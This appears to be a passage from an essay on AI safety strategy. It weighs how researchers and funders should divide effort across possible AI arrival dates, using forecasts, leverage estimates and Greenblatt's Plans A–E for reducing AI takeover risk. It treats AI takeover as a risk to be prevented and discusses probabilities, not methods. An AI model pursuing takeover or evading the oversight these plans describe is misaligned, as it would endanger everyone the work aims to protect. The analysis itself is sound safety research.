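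They also ask what preventing a takeover would be worth. Preventing one disaster achieves less if the world then suffers another. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance that a future without an AI takeover would avoid four other ways of going badly wrong. Each figure in the table assumes that the world has already avoided the problems in the rows above it.

| Chance of success, in % | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
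|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't seize nearly everything | 76 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 87 | 80 |
| No other global catastrophe | 97 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 97 | 96 |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57 | 65 | 55 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| Society doesn't fix its values too early or fail to compromise | 50 | 55 | 40 | 35 | 42 | 40 |
| All four | 21 | 27 | 16 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 4.2 |

The two authors differ by a factor of four or five on how good the future is likely to be, but they agree that 2035 is the best of the three dates. On their figures, the future is worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. Early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and late arrival makes it likelier that authoritarian governments, China's in particular, control the technology. (The note gives 14 for Taylor's total for 2045, but her four figures multiply to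 16.)

In the terms used here, the 30–50% is a difference in stakes, so it belongs in the weights. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario. If success is worth 50% more in that scenario than in the 2027 one, she would have to lower the risk by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. If she also thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, she would have to lower it by 3 points.

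MacAskill and Taylor put little trust in the numbers. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 come out best. Their point that leverage depends on more than neglectedness is more durable.

### Why workers and funders get different answers

How hard it is to reach 1.5 times as much risk reduction depends on how fast the field grows. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If all work on takeover risk grew at that rate, the total would be 2.1 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Under logarithmic returns, a researcher's year of work would then reduce the risk 2.1 to 6 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, well above 1.5. Under the square-root curve, the range is 1.5 to 2.4, so with 10% growth she would only just break even.

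A funder can invest her money and spend it later, whereas a researcher can't save up this year's working hours. If her money grows as fast as the field does, then under logarithmic returns this growth exactly cancels the effect of crowding. Only the difference in the future's value remains, and it favours 2035. Under the square-root curve, crowding reduces her impact less, so the case for 2035 is stronger.

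Forethought reaches the same conclusions with a more practical argument. If AI research is automated in 2027, the limiting factor is capable people. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well, because building organisations and training newcomers takes time. If automation comes later, a funder can expand gradually. A slower takeoff might also let her hire any number of AI researchers, all equally skilled. MacAskill and Taylor therefore find it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately should prepare for early arrival, and think funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035. They tentatively recommend focusing on even later dates for work that would improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, since the world is then more likely to survive long enough to benefit.

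### The penalty for each decade

In an online discussion about academic careers, one commenter estimated that leverage falls by a factor of ten for every decade that AI takes to arrive. They thought that, at the growth rate of the time, there might be almost 1,000 times as much safety work if AI takes 20 years as if it takes five. They settled on a factor of 20 per decade for neglectedness, then halved it because present work might be twice as tractable if AI arrives later. Another reader would have guessed a factor of three to five per decade.

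The estimate depends heavily on growth. The table shows how much less an extra researcher adds if AI arrives ten years later, before adjusting for tractability.

| Growth in total work per year | Total work after ten years | Loss of leverage, logarithm | Loss of leverage, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 9.3 times | 9.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 35% | 20 times | 20 times | 4.5 times |
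| 58% | about 100 times | about 100 times | about 10 times |

The last row is the growth rate implied by a 1,000-fold increase in work over 15 years, about 58% a year. A field is unlikely to sustain that rate because it would soon run out of people to recruit. A tenfold penalty is therefore possible but looks high, and it applies only to direct work. The commenter accepted that someone who recruits and trains others could overcome the penalty, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model.

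Another objection is that crowding may matter less than whether a scenario is already lost or already safe. According to Delaney's *What timelines to act on*, if the overall danger is low, most of the remaining danger is in scenarios where AI arrives unusually early, so people should prepare for those. If the danger is very high, the scenarios that people can still save are probably those where AI arrives late.

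Suppose a given effort always improves the odds of success by 10%. If the world has a 50% chance of coping with early arrival and a 95% chance of coping with late arrival, the effort adds 2.4 percentage points in the early scenario and 0.4 in the late one. If the chances are instead 1% and 50%, it adds 0.1 percentage points in the early scenario and 2.4 in the late one. In this second case, the effort raises the chance of success about 24 times as much in the late scenario, a larger difference than almost any plausible effect of crowding.

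But relying on this requires confidence that the problem is almost hopeless if AI arrives early. A reader raised the issue in a comment on the post about takeoff speeds, and the reply was that it should change the calculation only modestly, because no argument about the problem's difficulty is very robust. This agrees with the log-normal argument about problems of very uncertain difficulty.

### How far the forecasts differ

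When Cotton-Barratt gathered his estimates, his colleagues thought advanced AI had less than a 20% chance of arriving early (before 2035). Most forecasts people discussed in 2026 are much earlier, but they still differ widely.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is for | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 2031 |
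| Toby Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned, and doubles the pace of science | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

Forecasters disagree partly because they use different milestones, and full automation of AI research could come years before AI doubles the pace of science. The medians also don't show how unsure each forecaster is. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord points out that Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a 10% chance that his milestone is more than 25 years away. Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that people should plan for the whole range instead of asking whether the date is near or far.

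These differences affect how many people each scenario should get. Ord gives his milestone about a 10% chance of arriving before 2029, while Greenblatt's forecast implies roughly 28% for his. Under logarithmic returns, and before any adjustment for leverage, a community of 100 would put about 10 people on the earliest scenario using Ord's estimate and about 28 using Greenblatt's. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi reports that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in AI forecasting for 2025, which is a good reason to listen to him about the next year or two but weaker evidence about the 2030s.

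Ord thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it, and that they undervalue projects that take five years or more. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so writing one keeps 80% of its expected value. This estimate ignores neglectedness, which he accepts can matter more than the risk of being late. Overall, he guesses that when someone's best option would otherwise be a project that takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time.

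One reply to Ord accepted the wide range of dates but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival, because early scenarios are more dangerous and a world that resembles the present one is easier to plan for. It added that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, but that the reverse is less true. It put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

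*Timelines to what?*, an essay from June 2026, uses the same forecast from Greenblatt to show how much the result can depend on leverage. It starts from his rough view of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which is later than when he expects the technology to arrive. It then multiplies the probability of each period by a guess at the leverage in that period.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjustment |
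|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The essay applies this to someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Without the adjustment, she should take the degree, which is worth 63 (1.4 × 45), compared with 60 for going straight to work. With the adjustment, she should go straight to work, which is worth about 87, compared with 61 for the degree. Going straight to work becomes the better choice once the leverage of the first period exceeds 1.2. The figure of 3 comes from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay says that its multipliers may be totally wrong.

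*Enough about AI timelines* argues that a plan which depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. This is good advice for someone whose best option is several times better than the next, but it doesn't help the student, because her two options are close whatever she does.

Delaney tentatively concludes that people should plan for a date around the 30th percentile of their forecast, which is early 2029 on Greenblatt's forecast and about 2033 on Ord's. This rule is a compromise, and Delaney adds that even people who share a forecast should specialise in different dates, with staff at AI companies concentrating on very early arrival and students still at school on later dates.

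None of these calculations shows how many people are already preparing for each date, and Delaney suggests that someone should find out. Ord believes early arrival gets plenty of attention among people who work on AI risk, another reply to him denies that they are hedging well, and *Timelines to what?* guesses that the present division is about right. Without a count, nobody can tell whether the next researcher should prepare for 2028 or 2038, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

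### What still fits before the end of 2027

In December 2026, Forethought's earliest scenario will be at most thirteen months away, compared with almost two years when the note came out. Suppose a researcher could have lowered the risk in that scenario by 1.5 points with two years of work. With half the time, she might lower it by only 0.75 points. She could still lower the risk in the 2035 scenario by about 1 point, so working on that scenario becomes the better choice even before she considers which is more likely.

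There is no longer time for a book, a master's degree or outreach to schools. A newcomer who needs nine months of training has four months left to use it. The remaining options are mostly for people already in position, such as safety and policy staff inside AI companies, or researchers who can write detailed plans for techniques that already work.

The shortage of time therefore makes early arrival more neglected and also leaves it with less low-hanging fruit. Suppose a scenario offers 20 useful tasks, of which only five take less than a year. When a year remains, only those five are worth starting. If five people are already working on them, a sixth may add nothing, even though the field is tiny. Cotton-Barratt's formula would still assign her work a high value, because it depends on the total amount of work and doesn't account for how long each task takes. A planner who uses the formula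 for a scenario this close should first list the tasks that someone could finish in time.

### How much political will there is

Scenarios can also differ in how hard governments and companies try to make AI safe. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of careful work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power, and in Plan E almost nobody tries. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

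Greenblatt considers how likely each situation is and how much risk remains in it, and concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. The test used for dates helps explain this. Under Plan A, little risk remains, and a large international effort would already be working on it. Under Plan E, the risk is enormous, but a new safety technique achieves nothing if no one will use it. The returns curve for technical research therefore starts flat, and effort should go into persuading people to care. Under Plans C and D, the danger is still serious, few people are working on it, and someone inside the company can apply the findings. This also makes the company's staff and leadership especially important.

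As with takeoff speed, people can change which scenario happens. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E, where the risk is 75%, to Plan A, where it is 7%, lowers the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. If Plan C had a probability of 40%, researchers would have to lower the risk within it by 1.7 points for the same effect. Whether political work is the better choice depends on how hard it is to move that one point of probability. Delaney notes that anyone who expects the present US administration to ignore such work has a reason to plan for later dates.

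Others put more effort into the ambitious plans. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes a report in which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compare four scenarios and prefer one called "Off Switch and Halt". On the essay's reading, they prefer it because it depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. Those are reasons to want that scenario, but a case for working on it also needs an argument that researchers can make it more likely, or that preparing for it achieves a lot if it happens. Greenblatt has also considered high political will. In July 2026 he and five co-authors published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project presented as the least bad plan it knew of.

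### Handing unfinished research to AI

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that research can be useful even if AI arrives too early for people to finish it. If AI systems take over much of safety research shortly before the critical period, people can give them half-finished work to continue. Without it, the systems would have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to the theory of how rational agents make decisions, which might take human researchers decades to make useful.

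If he is right, the returns curve changes shape. Suppose a project takes 30 researcher-years and people have time for only ten. Those ten years alone achieve nothing, because the curve is flat until the project is complete. Now suppose AI systems will add some amount of work, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 researcher-years. With no human work, the AI systems have a 70% chance of finishing the project. Each year of human work raises that chance by one percentage point, so the curve is no longer flat at the start.

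But the gain per year of human work is small, because the AI systems would probably have finished anyway. If they could add anything up to 1,000 researcher-years, each human year would raise the chance of finishing by only 0.1 percentage points. Human labour is worth most here if AI help is modest. Nesov's case is stronger where humans contribute by choosing a good direction, because extra computing power doesn't replace that choice and the systems might otherwise finish the wrong project.

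One commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that half a paper is better than nothing but estimated that such research is still about ten times less useful if advanced AI arrives early. He argued that the time could go into safety work on existing systems or into policy, and that a mistaken theory might mislead the AI systems. He also suspected that researchers who like long-term theory want a reason to continue it. His factor of ten is a guess, but if it is right, theory needs to be ten times as valuable when finished as the more immediate work.

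Someone must also carry out the handover. Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI systems will pursue a line of research only if a company's leaders, or the systems they rely on, choose it, so researchers should make their work credible to those leaders. John Wentworth thought the leaders mattered little, because at least one company would keep selling outsiders access to models close to the best. Others answered that companies might keep their strongest models or most of their computing power for themselves. If progress had become very fast, a model 90 days behind the best could be much weaker.

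This dispute affects which preparations count as low-hanging fruit. A researcher should learn to direct AI systems well if Wentworth is right, and build a reputation with the companies if Jurkovic is right. On either view, writing down how to check whether a result is correct is useful, since no one can safely hand over work they can't check. Work that needs a long stretch of calendar time has to start before the handover. Another commenter gave the example of ageing research, where people have to collect data for years before any AI system can analyse them.

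A result from October 2026 suggests that the handover can disappoint. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, built a system to automate parts of its own research. In *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold*, carried by LessWrong.ru, the team reports that the system didn't make its researchers more productive, though it did reveal some of the ways automated safety research goes wrong. This is one team's experience with one system, and a better model or a different design might have helped.

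If automation starts to work, it will make the scenarios differ more. In a slow takeoff, AI systems doing research would have years to add to the total amount of research, so a year of human work done today would count for less. In a fast takeoff, they would have only weeks or months, so the work people had already done would still make up much of the total.
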